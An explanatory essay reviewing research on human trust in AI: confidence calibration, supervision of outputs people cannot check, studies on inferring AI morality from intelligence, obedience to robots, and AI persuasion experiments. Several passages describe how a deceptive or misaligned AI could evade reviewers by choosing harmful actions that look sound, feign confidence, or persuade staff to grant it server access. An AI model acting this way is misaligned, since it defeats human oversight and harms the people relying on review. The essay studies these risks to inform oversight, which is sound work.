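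A model's stated confidence can help people judge its answers if it reflects how likely those answers are to be right. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to that confidence, and they became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This method depends on how well the model's internal confidence tracks the truth, and a deceptive model could sound sure regardless of its internal confidence.

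Telling people about a system's limitations has produced more modest results. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an image classifier's predictions for 15 skin lesions, each with a reliability score and a map of the pixels that had mattered most. Beforehand, different groups received different amounts of information. One group learned that slightly blurring or rotating a picture could change the prediction. This was the only briefing that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only for ratings of individual cases. The set of 15 cases people saw mattered much more than what they had read.

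Participants' calibration did not improve as they went through the cases either, perhaps because they never learned which lesions were malignant. They could see 15 verdicts without knowing how many were right. The drivers who practised with a malfunction in the simulator experiments could at least tell when the car had stopped.

Correcting an AI's answer may do more than explaining it to bring a user's trust in line with what the AI deserves. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes a chatbot that estimates how much a user trusts it and how much trust it deserves, and intervenes when the two differ too much. In fifteen sessions on hiring, finance and law, its rules responded to over-trust with explanations, but according to the logs, corrections narrowed the gap in all 6 cases where someone made one. Six cases without a control group are very little evidence. The chatbot's estimate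 of its own trustworthiness also came largely from a human observer's judgement, so the method assumes that somebody present can recognise a bad answer.

How much people rely on an AI also depends on whether they see its advice before or after answering themselves. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. But in the maths-test experiment, people who saw the model's forecast first stayed close to it and avoided very large errors. Committing first makes people more independent, which helps if they have information the model lacks but is otherwise harmful.

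### Supervising work that people cannot check

If people cannot tell an AI's errors from its correct answers, they override both equally often and the ratio is 1. Any overriding then reduces the accuracy of a machine that is right more than half the time. For example, supervisors who overrode a random tenth of the 99% machine's answers would reduce its accuracy to 89.2%. If they approved every answer, accuracy would stay at 99%, but they would not be supervising.

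Better AI makes this problem worse because the required ratio rises with accuracy. The flight simulation also suggests that busy people notice fewer failures when a machine performs steadily, and long use may erode the skills needed to catch those failures.

A second opinion can help if it is independent. Suppose two reviewers each object to half of the errors and 5% of the correct answers, and override the machine only when both object. Together they override 25% of the errors and 0.25% of the correct answers, a ratio of 100, which barely breaks even if the machine is right 99% of the time. If three such reviewers must all object, the ratio rises to 1,000, but they catch only an eighth of the errors. Three doctors from the same medical school, or three copies of the same AI, will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is much weaker evidence.

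Organisations could test whether their supervisors help by slipping in cases with known answers and recording how often people reject the machine's correct and incorrect answers. The planted errors might also keep people alert, much as varying reliability did in the simulator. A reviewer who catches half the errors of the machine that is right 99% of the time helps only if they reject fewer than about 1 in 200 of its correct answers. Measuring such a low rate well takes thousands of correct answers.

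This kind of testing works best for honest mistakes. A misaligned AI that understood its reviewers could choose harmful actions that looked unusually sound, so that reviewers objected to them less often than to its good actions. The ratio would then be below 1, and researchers could not tell this from a high score on planted errors.

When people cannot judge individual outputs, they still have to decide whether to use the system for the task at all. If a machine is right 99% of the time and an undetected error does more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a correct action, even random vetoes reduce the expected harm. Blocking every action would reduce it further, so it makes sense to withhold the machine's access or find a version of the task whose results someone can check.

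## Experiments on whether people take intelligence for good intentions

Nobody wonders about the motives of a robot that miscounts bricks. People do have to form some view of what a more capable AI is after, and since they can't inspect its goals, they may judge them by its intelligence. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested whether people do this in nine online experiments in the United Kingdom, four of them pilots. They give the total number of participants as 3,895, although the nine samples add up to 3,913. They also describe all nine studies as pre-registered, meaning that they published their plans in advance. (Their supplement lists Study 1a as an exception, but also links to a registration for it.)

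### Tom and OmegaAI

In the five main studies, participants read about an imaginary machine called OmegaAI or an imaginary man called Tom. In Study 1a, they learned that experts had found the agent's intelligence, or its morality, to be either extremely high or very low, and had to assume the experts were right. They then rated how intelligent, moral, trustworthy and dangerous the agent was from 1 to 7.

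In Study 1b, participants rated the same agent twice, first when it had very low intelligence (or morality) and again after a breakthrough quickly raised that one trait to an extremely high level. The breakthrough was an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI and a pill for Tom. The description mentioned no other change, so if participants thought OmegaAI was more moral after its intelligence rose, they had presumably inferred this from its intelligence.

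They might have meant only that a cleverer machine would understand moral rules better. For Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore asked about moral competence and moral motivation separately. The competence questions covered whether the agent knew moral norms, could foresee the good and bad effects of its actions, and could justify them. The motivation questions covered whether it cared about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. The description also defined intelligence narrowly, as skill at achieving whatever goals the agent had. Study 2b used the sudden breakthrough again, with these average ratings:

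| | AI before | AI after | Human before | Human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 2.29 | 6.00 | 2.19 | 6.45 |
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

Participants expected the more intelligent machine to care more about people. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by the standard deviation of individual changes. Trust in the AI rose by 2.04 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.94, so d was 1.05. For expected moral motivation, d was 1.07 for the AI and 0.56 for the human. Trust in the human barely changed (d = 0.12), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

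One explanation is a halo effect, in which one good trait makes a person or thing look better in every way. Myers and Everett doubt that this is the full explanation, partly because participants expected intelligence to improve moral competence more than moral motivation. A halo effect alone should also have made the more intelligent AI look clearly safer. In Study 2b it looked slightly safer, but the evidence was weak, and in several other studies it looked more dangerous.

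### How clever the machine was to begin with

The rise in trust in Study 2b is less impressive than it sounds, because trust in OmegaAI started far below trust in Tom and only caught up. People had good reason to distrust OmegaAI at first, since it was described as very unintelligent. Someone deciding whether to trust a highly intelligent AI is more likely to compare it with the fairly capable systems they already know.

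Pilot C came closest to that comparison. Participants first rated an AI comparable to ChatGPT and then read that it was rapidly becoming superintelligent. They then thought it slightly more moral, but trusted it slightly less, with the trust rating falling from 3.82 to 3.64. The data are barely better evidence for a fall than for no change. Myers and Everett's statement that higher intelligence increased trust across all their studies is therefore too strong.

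The next table compares the effect of higher intelligence on ratings of the AI in the eight studies that used the 1-to-7 scale. Some effects are differences between two groups' ratings, and others are changes in the same people's ratings.

| Study | What participants compared | Perceived intelligence | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Future AI that never matches humans, or surpasses them | +1.92 | +0.54 | +1.03 |
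| Pilot B | AI that fails at vaccine research, or excels at it | +1.82 | +1.53 | −0.32 |
| Pilot C | ChatGPT-like AI before and after a breakthrough | +0.95 | −0.18 | +0.83 |
| Pilot D | Basic autonomous AI before and after a breakthrough | +2.25 | +0.41 | +0.89 |
| Study 1a | Very unintelligent or extremely intelligent AI | +3.99 | +1.59 | +0.01 |
| Study 1b | Very unintelligent AI before and after a breakthrough | +3.42 | +1.80 | +0.02 |
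| Study 2a | AI very bad or very good at achieving its goals | +4.09 | +1.97 | −0.11 |
| Study 2b | AI very bad at achieving its goals, before and after a breakthrough | +3.71 | +2.04 | −0.37 |

Trust rose by 1.6 to 2.0 points when the comparison began with a very unintelligent machine. In Pilots A, C and D, whose descriptions sound most like public debate about superintelligence, trust rose by at most about half a point, and perceived danger rose by more. Pilot B is an outlier, probably because its clever AI had also found a promising vaccine. Myers and Everett acknowledge that this mixed up intelligence with doing good.

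The descriptions also differed in other ways, so the starting point may not fully explain the pattern. But this evidence suggests that people trust a stupid machine much more when they learn it has become clever, whereas learning that a capable machine has become superintelligent may not increase their trust at all.

### More trustworthy and more dangerous

The 365 participants in Study 3 were asked directly what they thought a leap in intelligence would change about an agent that, again, had started with very low intelligence. They answered on sliders from −50 (drastically reduced) to 50 (drastically increased).

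| Expected change | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 19.45 | 19.19 |
| Moral motivation | 14.19 | 11.81 |
| Trustworthiness | 18.05 | 3.55 |
| Danger | 12.80 | 4.23 |

On average, participants expected the AI to become both more trustworthy (d = 0.78) and more dangerous (d = 0.46). These expectations are compatible, since a surgeon with a sharper scalpel might deserve more trust with an operation but would also do more damage if he were malicious. Myers and Everett suggest that their results on danger varied so much between studies because intelligence makes an AI seem more able to do harm but less inclined to.

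The total score on a trust questionnaire can hide changes in how someone sees an AI. Myers and Everett note that a widely used scale of trust in automation reverses the score for a question about harmful outcomes, so expecting more harm counts as less trust. Someone who came to see a superintelligent AI as both more reliable and more dangerous could end up with the same total as before.

In Study 3, participants' expectations about trustworthiness were more strongly related to expected moral motivation than to expected moral competence. In a model that included both, each extra point of expected motivation went with 0.66 points more expected trustworthiness. Among people who expected the same improvement in motivation, each extra point of expected competence went with 0.22 points less trustworthiness. Perhaps an agent with better moral understanding but no better motives reminded them of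 a con man. These are correlations between answers by the same people, so they don't show that changing one belief would change the other.

The last two columns of ratings also show that inferred goodwill can't be the only reason intelligence raised trust in the AI. Participants expected Tom and OmegaAI to improve morally by similar amounts, but they expected the gain in trustworthiness to be about five times as large for OmegaAI. This may be partly because people had little trust in an unintelligent machine, whereas in Study 2b they already trusted an unintelligent man fairly well. People may also care more about competence in a machine.

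Varying an agent's morality tests more directly how much motives matter. In Study 1a, high morality and high intelligence raised trust in the AI equally (d = 1.16 for both). In Study 1b, morality had a slightly larger effect (d = 1.19) than intelligence (d = 1.02). The gap was far larger for Tom, whose trust rating rose by 2.88 points with high morality and 0.24 with high intelligence. Myers and Everett think people may see an immoral man as cruel but an immoral machine as unable to understand morality. If so, people would be slow to suspect an AI that understood morality but had other goals.

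### Whether the inference is sound

In these experiments, ability earned trust when the machine had been incompetent, probably partly because participants treated ability as a sign of good intentions. This complicates the claim that ability doesn't earn trust. In Lee and See's terms, participants judged the system's purpose from its performance. If the orthogonality thesis is right, a person who reasons this way could give a misaligned AI access just because it had impressed them.

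Myers and Everett cite recent work by Takemoto and colleagues in which more capable deployed models tended to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. A participant who had noticed this in the chatbots they use could sensibly expect a cleverer one to behave better too, without holding any view about the logical relationship between intelligence and goals.

Myers and Everett answer that the correlation comes largely from deliberate safety work. Developers train models on human judgements of their answers, give them written principles to follow, and pay testers to provoke bad behaviour. A capable model that never had this training, or later had it undone, does not show the same agreement with human morals.

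Suppose that developers have given careful safety training to 90 of 100 leading models but only 50 of 100 weak ones, and that models are safe if they have had the training and unsafe otherwise. Someone who knows only that a model is a leading one should think it 90% likely to be safe, so its ability is useful evidence. If they then learn that it is one of the ten that did not get the training, they should no longer treat its ability as evidence of safety. The participants' rule of thumb could therefore work well enough for products from companies that do this training, but fail badly for a stolen or modified model.

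The rule could also become less reliable if people believe it. Voters and politicians who believe that smarter AI is automatically safer have less reason to insist on the safety work that made the belief roughly true.

The defence is also weaker for moral motivation than for moral competence. Myers and Everett argue that current training produces behaviour people approve of, which is different from concern for human welfare. But a user may not need real concern if the behaviour is reliable. The distinction matters most where a model's behaviour might change, for example when its input suggests that nobody will check its work.

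It is also unclear how many participants reasoned from intelligence itself. Some may have assumed that anyone able to build such a clever machine would also have trained it to behave well. Myers and Everett think this unlikely, because the description attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone and because participants made the same inference about Tom. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that OmegaAI's developers had done no safety training. If those participants still thought the cleverer version cared more about people, their inference would be hard to defend.

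Participants in Study 1a rated even the extremely intelligent AI as less moral than the average person, at −0.76 on a scale from −3 to 3. In an earlier paper, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that people who agreed with an AI's moral advice still expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser.

### Which machines people judge by their motives

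How much people care about an AI system's motives depends on the system. In a 2026 preprint, *Trust in artificial intelligence is agent-specific and multidimensional*, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett studied people's trust in AI generally and in 20 specific systems. According to a summary of the results in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), ratings of a system's performance and of its morality both correlated with trust in all 20. Performance was the stronger indicator of trust for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, and morality for others, such as autonomous killer drones.

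This seems sensible. A driver can check a map by following it, and bad motives behind the map could do her little harm. If a drone chooses the wrong targets, it does more harm the more accurately it hits them. An AI agent with access to a company's bank account is presumably more like the drone, so people might judge AI agents more by their apparent motives as the agents take on more important work. But they might misjudge those motives. Everett and colleagues mention a preprint in which people saw sycophantic AI tools, which tell users what they want to hear, as more intelligent and more moral.

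### Agency and the fear of betrayal

Intelligence might also reduce trust by making a machine seem more capable of betraying its user. *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, a theoretical paper by Bart Vanneste and Phanish Puranam, considers how trust depends on how far an AI appears to think, plan and act for itself. An AI that appears to do so will look more capable, which should increase trust. People will also pay more attention to whether the AI itself is trustworthy and less to whether its designer is. But they will expect to feel worse if it lets them down, because people dislike betrayal itself, in addition to any loss it causes.

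Vanneste and Puranam expect that making an AI seem more like an agent could either raise or lower trust. It could lower trust if the AI's failures feel like betrayals. For example, if a plain scheduling program fails 5% of the time and each failure means a loss of 100 for its user, the expected loss is 5. An assistant with a name, a voice and apparent plans of its own does the same job. If the feeling of betrayal is as bad as losing another 50, each of its failures is equivalent to a loss of 150. The user would then prefer the assistant only if it failed less than 3.3% of the time or had some other advantage. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, Vanneste and Puranam warn developers that human names and voices may backfire for this reason.

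The available experiment gives their theory only limited support. *Till Tech Do Us Part* describes an experimental financial market in which participants could hand decisions to a human or an algorithmic adviser, with the same risk of betrayal from each. Fear of betrayal made people significantly less willing to use the human adviser, which reduced their earnings by 20%. It had no such effect with the algorithm. This fits the idea that people saw the algorithm as a mere tool, but comparing a human with an algorithm can't show how agent-like an AI would have to be to arouse the same fear.

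Pilots C and D don't settle it either. The AI in Pilot D, which had become an autonomous agent, gained a little trust, while the ChatGPT-like AI in Pilot C lost a little. Vanneste and Puranam's theory allows both outcomes, and the AI in Pilot D had also started out less capable. A better test would describe two equally intelligent machines, one that only answers questions and one that makes its own plans, and ask people how they would feel if each deceived them.

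### What imaginary machines leave out

Participants in these studies read a paragraph about OmegaAI's intelligence and were told to take it as given. Outside an experiment, people usually learn how capable a system is by watching it succeed and fail, and they might not assume good motives in an AI that had just made a silly mistake. Participants who rated the same machine before and after a breakthrough may also have guessed that the experimenters expected their ratings to change. That can't explain the results of Studies 1a and 2a, because each person in them gave only one set of ratings.

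The trust question was a single item asking to what extent the agent "would be trustworthy". It didn't specify what the agent would be trusted with, so participants may have had anything in mind from homework to nuclear weapons. It also measured a belief about the machine, which is not yet trust by Lee and See's definition. The moral motivation score is better because it averages three questions, but one of them asks whether the agent is unbiased and impartial. People might consider a clever machine impartial, like a good set of scales, without thinking that it cares about anyone.

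The British samples also limit the findings. Everett and colleagues report that average trust in AI varies widely between countries, and that people can trust it equally for different reasons. In one comparison, Americans trusted algorithms less if they worried that an algorithm would overlook what was distinctive about them, while for Indians familiarity with the algorithm mattered more. The link people make between intelligence and morality could also vary between countries. It may also have changed during the project, which ran from February 2022 to July 2025 (Everett, 2026, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*). Within the British samples, people who knew more about AI were generally about as likely to make this link as people who knew less.

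People may not make this inference consistently even about other humans. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when a person had acquired it through a brain implant or similar technology. Yet Tom's pill made him seem slightly more moral. Myers and Everett suggest that brain enhancement may strike people as unnatural in a way that an improved AI does not, but this doesn't explain why a pill would differ from an implant.

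Most importantly, nobody in these experiments had to rely on OmegaAI or do what it said. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people said they trusted an AI but didn't use it, and other research in which people used an AI despite saying they didn't trust it. In one preprint, people from several cultures reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after hearing from either.

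## Experiments on obeying and being persuaded by machines

People might do what a machine asks even if they doubt its competence or motives. Most experiments on this borrow from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In his 1960s studies, an experimenter in a lab coat got ordinary people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks by telling them to go on. Later researchers replaced the experimenter with a robot and usually set much milder tasks.

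### Robots that pressed people to continue

In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand, from .jpg to .png, for up to 80 minutes. The experimenter was either an actor in a lab coat or a Nao, a 58 cm robot with a childlike voice. Participants were told twice aloud and once in writing that they could leave at any time. If they tried to stop, the experimenter responded with a series of four prods, from "Please continue" to "The experiment requires that you continue", and they could leave only after resisting all four.

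Two members of the team described the protests in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). People argued with the robot as if it were a person, offered it compromises and reminded it that they were free to leave. Many then carried on renaming files. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, though they had obeyed it.

Other researchers have since varied the task and the robot. In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task in Poland with a different humanoid robot, Pepper. In *Obedience to robot*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) came closer to Milgram's experiment. They had a professor or a robot order people to give shocks to someone in the next room, an actor who felt nothing. Ethical rules limited the experiment to ten buttons, the last marked 150 volts.

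*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) describes a task in which participants searched blurred radar images for hostile vehicles. They could practise until they felt ready for a test, but when they asked to move on, a coach urged them to keep practising, up to four times. The coach was a woman, a Nao or a modified Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner).

| Experiment | What counted as obeying | Machine | Human |
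|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier and colleagues | Renaming files for 80 minutes | 46% | 86% |
| Maj and colleagues | Continuing to rename files | 63% | 75% |
| Grzyb and colleagues | Pressing all ten shock buttons | 90% | 90% |
| *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* | Extra practice after first asking to stop | 9.6 minutes (Nao), 9.8 (Roomba) | 21.5 minutes |

People usually obey a human more often than a machine, but the gap ranges from zero to 40 percentage points. The equal obedience rates in the shock experiment are weak evidence that people obey both equally. Each group had only 20 people, so the true rates could easily differ by ten points or more, and nearly everyone in both groups obeyed, leaving little room for a difference to show.

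People can also obey a robot halfheartedly. People supervised by the robot Pepper renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for those supervised by a human, according to SWPS University, where Maj works. In the radar experiment, however, people with a robot coach gave up sooner, but until then they searched each image about as carefully.

### Following a robot through smoke

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire. A robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" first led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. For some volunteers, it entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. According to Schneier on Security's *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (2016), for several others the robot stopped moving, and an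 experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke.

Ubergizmo (2016) reported that 26 of 30 participants followed the robot and two stayed in the room; the researchers excluded the other two for unrelated reasons. Schneier on Security gives the number of volunteers as 42, which probably includes extra versions of the experiment. Robinette had expected he would have to convince people that the robot was trustworthy.

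The researchers found only one way to stop people following, which was to have the robot make mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some people followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

It is hard to say how much these people trusted the robot. The team suggested that participants may have felt they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. If they guessed that the fire was fake, they risked nothing by following the robot.

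### Whose authority people obeyed

Participants who obeyed a robot that said "the experiment requires that you continue" may have been obeying the scientists who put it there. IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* quotes the 2013 paper as saying that people may transfer the authority from the robot to a person. In that experiment, a hidden human operator was in fact controlling the Nao robot.

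The actor in the lab coat also had the laboratory behind him, so the gap between 86% and 46% shows that a human adds to the laboratory's authority or that a robot takes away from it. It doesn't show how many of the 46% would have kept going if the prods had appeared on a screen.

A follow-up by the same group, *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), came close to that test by comparing the Nao with a disc-shaped robot and a computer server that made sounds and flashed lights. With the server, 50% of people finished, compared with 46% for the Nao and 38% for the disc. The researchers found no effect of the machine's body, or of whether people thought it was acting on its own, and suggested that its perceived status as an authority may matter more. If a server can do as well as a humanoid robot, most of the authority probably comes from the role the experimenters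 gave the machine.

The laboratory setting does not fully explain why people obey robots, though. In the radar experiment, the experimenter left the room, a program ran the robots without a hidden operator, and people still practised for nearly ten more minutes. In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, a field study by Agrawal and Williams, a robot guarded the exit of a building and gave instructions to people who had no reason to think it had the right to. About 60% complied. They saw the robot as less aggressive than those who refused did, so threats probably did not make them comply. But they may have assumed that whoever ran the building had put the robot there.

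Claiming authority can also backfire. Saunderson and Nejat (2021) had a robot try to change people's answers in attention and memory tasks. It was more persuasive as a peer than as a boss who handed out rewards and penalties. As a boss it persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women, according to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*

Borrowed authority is a flaw in the experiments, but most AI systems also have it in actual use. A hospital that installs an AI to assign nurses to wards lends it the hospital's authority, and a nurse who disobeys may have to answer to the hospital. Whose authority it is matters more when an AI acts against its owner's wishes. The AI could still benefit from its owner's authority as long as nobody noticed, but it might lose much of its influence once the owner disowned it.

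### Working for an AI manager

Workers have more to lose than volunteers renaming files, because a manager can affect their pay. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) describes an experiment in which two functioning AI managers scored people's work in real time and set their pay accordingly. The AI managers scored more harshly than human managers, and workers earned 40% less under them.

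The workers stayed motivated anyway. Under a human manager, workers felt more unfairly treated the further their score fell below their own assessment of their work. A low score from an AI affected their sense of fairness less. Motivation rose and fell with perceived fairness under both kinds of manager, so the AI could pay less without discouraging people. The paper calls this a blind spot to exploitation by AI.

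Perhaps people assume that a machine has no favourites and no wish to save money at their expense, though this would be wrong for any AI whose owner had told it to cut costs. These managers judged work and did not order anyone to do something objectionable, so the result is more about accepting bad terms than obeying orders.

Participants in such experiments may also credit a machine with more judgement than it has. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI manager would evaluate their performance and give the best player a bonus. The recipient was actually chosen at random, but participants didn't know this when they rated the manager afterwards.

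### Competing with expert persuaders

People who obey a machine may still disagree with it, as those who argued with the Nao did. Persuasion changes what people think, and language models have become very good at it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models and skilled humans persuaded 6,923 people across four experiments.

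In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They then discussed it in writing, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a human, either of which tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each kind of human shifted participants' ratings relative to the control group, and how many additional points the AI shifted them.

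| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The humans had good conditions in most respects. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. No individual layperson or debater clearly beat the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

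In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI was about three times as effective, but this ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

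### What makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won mainly by saying more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about the debaters' length, its lead disappeared.

The debaters in that comparison had come back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They included more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved by an amount small enough to be due to chance, and the full-speed AI still led them by 4.1 points.

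Slowing the AI down also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people were persuaded. This compares group averages, so it doesn't show that adding a claim to a particular conversation would make it more persuasive. But the result is consistent with *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, which found that supplying information was the most effective strategy for changing political attitudes.

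The claims did not have to be true to persuade participants. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could also hardly tell true claims from false ones. The share of false claims they received was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up. Few people could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and participants had no particular reason to try.

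Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues mention earlier work in which an AI's effects on attitudes were unrelated to its effects on behaviour, and in which conversations full of information did less to produce political action. They therefore had the fundraising AI focus on what a donation would achieve.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from the first three experiments rate the policies again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after that experiment, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people donated.

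Earlier follow-ups covered only one or two months. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that people who had talked to an AI still believed less in conspiracy theories two months later. A decisive fact can settle a belief about a conspiracy, so such beliefs may be easier to change permanently than opinions on policy.

Persuasion that fades within months could still do lasting harm. If an AI persuades someone to give it access to a company's servers, that person only has to stay persuaded until the access is set up. Lasting persuasion matters more when an AI needs continuing support, such as votes for a law that would let it own property.

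### Whether it helps to know that the speaker is an AI

Participants in these experiments did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so the results can't show whether a warning would have protected them. Hackenburg and colleagues consider whether people will dismiss arguments they recognise as an AI's, but call the evidence for this weak. They cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. In Logg, Minson and Moore's advice experiments, people even gave identical estimates more weight when they believed an algorithm had produced them.

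The AI does not seem to need to pass for a human to be persuasive, either. Slowing it down made it seem 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but also made it less persuasive.

A label may do little because it identifies the speaker without showing that anything they say is false. A car buyer can distrust a salesman and still be impressed by what he says about fuel consumption. The cross-cultural research on moral advice suggests that people can likewise be influenced by an AI they say they distrust. Distrust helps most if it makes them check what they hear or end the conversation.

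Labels might work better if they described the AI's motives. "An AI wrote this" doesn't give readers a reason to suspect hostile motives, and people tend to assume that an intelligent machine means well. Researchers could tell some participants that the AI is rewarded for changing their minds, whether or not its claims are true. If those participants changed their minds as much as the others, distrust of a system's purpose would offer little protection against its arguments.

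### Dangerous requests

None of these experiments tested a request for anything like a password or control of a bank account. Renaming files harms nobody, and the most anyone could give away was £1. The shock experiment came closest to a dangerous request, but its participants may have reasonably suspected that a university would not let them hurt someone. People outside a laboratory could not safely assume this, so the 90% probably overstates how many would harm a stranger on a robot's orders.

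Payment may also have made people more compliant. They had agreed to take part, and some may have felt they owed the researchers their time. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not choose to have such conversations might respond differently, and that 14 minutes of attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. Most of these participants were also alone with the machine, whereas outside a laboratory, an accountant who receives a strange request from an AI can show it to a colleague.

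On the other hand, the results may be too reassuring because people had only short contact with the AI. An AI that worked with someone for months could learn which arguments moved them and begin with requests that seemed harmless. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. Their human persuaders were strangers, so a trusted friend or doctor might be more persuasive than the debaters were, and so might an AI that had become as familiar as a friend.

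Small effects can matter if an AI can approach many people. In the earlier example of 500 people deciding independently, doubling each person's chance of helping from 1% to 2% would raise the chance of finding at least ten helpers from 3.1% to about 54%. A 13-point shift in someone's view of a policy doesn't show whether an AI could persuade even one more person in a hundred to help with a request that looked dangerous.

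Employers could study obedience to machines more safely than psychologists can. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who clicks. They could also have an AI agent ask staff for access it should not have, and secretly block the access if anyone agreed. The staff would be doing their real jobs and would believe the request was real. The company could also record whether they asked a colleague first, and compare new staff with people who had used the agent for a year.

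## Trust in systems that people use for years

Most laboratory experiments on trust give people an hour or two with a machine they won't use again. Researchers have also followed people for much longer as they used automated systems at work or on the road, though some of these studies lasted only a few weeks.

| People and system | Data | Period | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 pilots with automatic collision avoidance | Interviews | First year of a planned four-year study | Accepted a system that pilots had resisted |
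| Drivers with partial automation | Video of 20 people | Four weeks | Let go of the wheel and used phones more |
| Judges with risk scores | Sentencing records | Several years | Followed the scores in part, and less over time |
| Doctors with an AI that spots growths | 1,443 examinations without the AI | Six months | Found fewer growths when working unaided |
| Users of a coding agent | Millions of interactions | About five months | Approved more actions automatically, but interrupted more |
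| Programmers at one company | 196,212 proposed code changes | 28 months | Reviewed a smaller share of the changes |

### Fighter pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground. It compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain and pulls up at the last instant. Pilots need this if, for example, they black out in a hard turn or focus so much on a target that they don't notice the ground. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98% of them.

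Pilots nevertheless resisted it fiercely at first, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation on air safety. Air Combat Command reports that the system pulled up 1,670 times without a failure in tests that ended in 2010. Besides reliability, test pilots' trust depended on whether the system pulled up the way they would have and whether it avoided nuisance activations, in which it takes over from a pilot who is in no danger.

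Nuisance activations matter because real emergencies are rare. By May 2016 the system was on more than 600 F-16s and had four confirmed saves. If each of those aircraft had flown 200 hours a year since September 2014, the system would have made about one save every 50,000 flight hours. A system that also interfered needlessly once every 1,000 hours would have produced 50 nuisance activations for each save. Waiting until the last instant reduces nuisance activations, because by then nearly any attentive pilot would already have pulled up.

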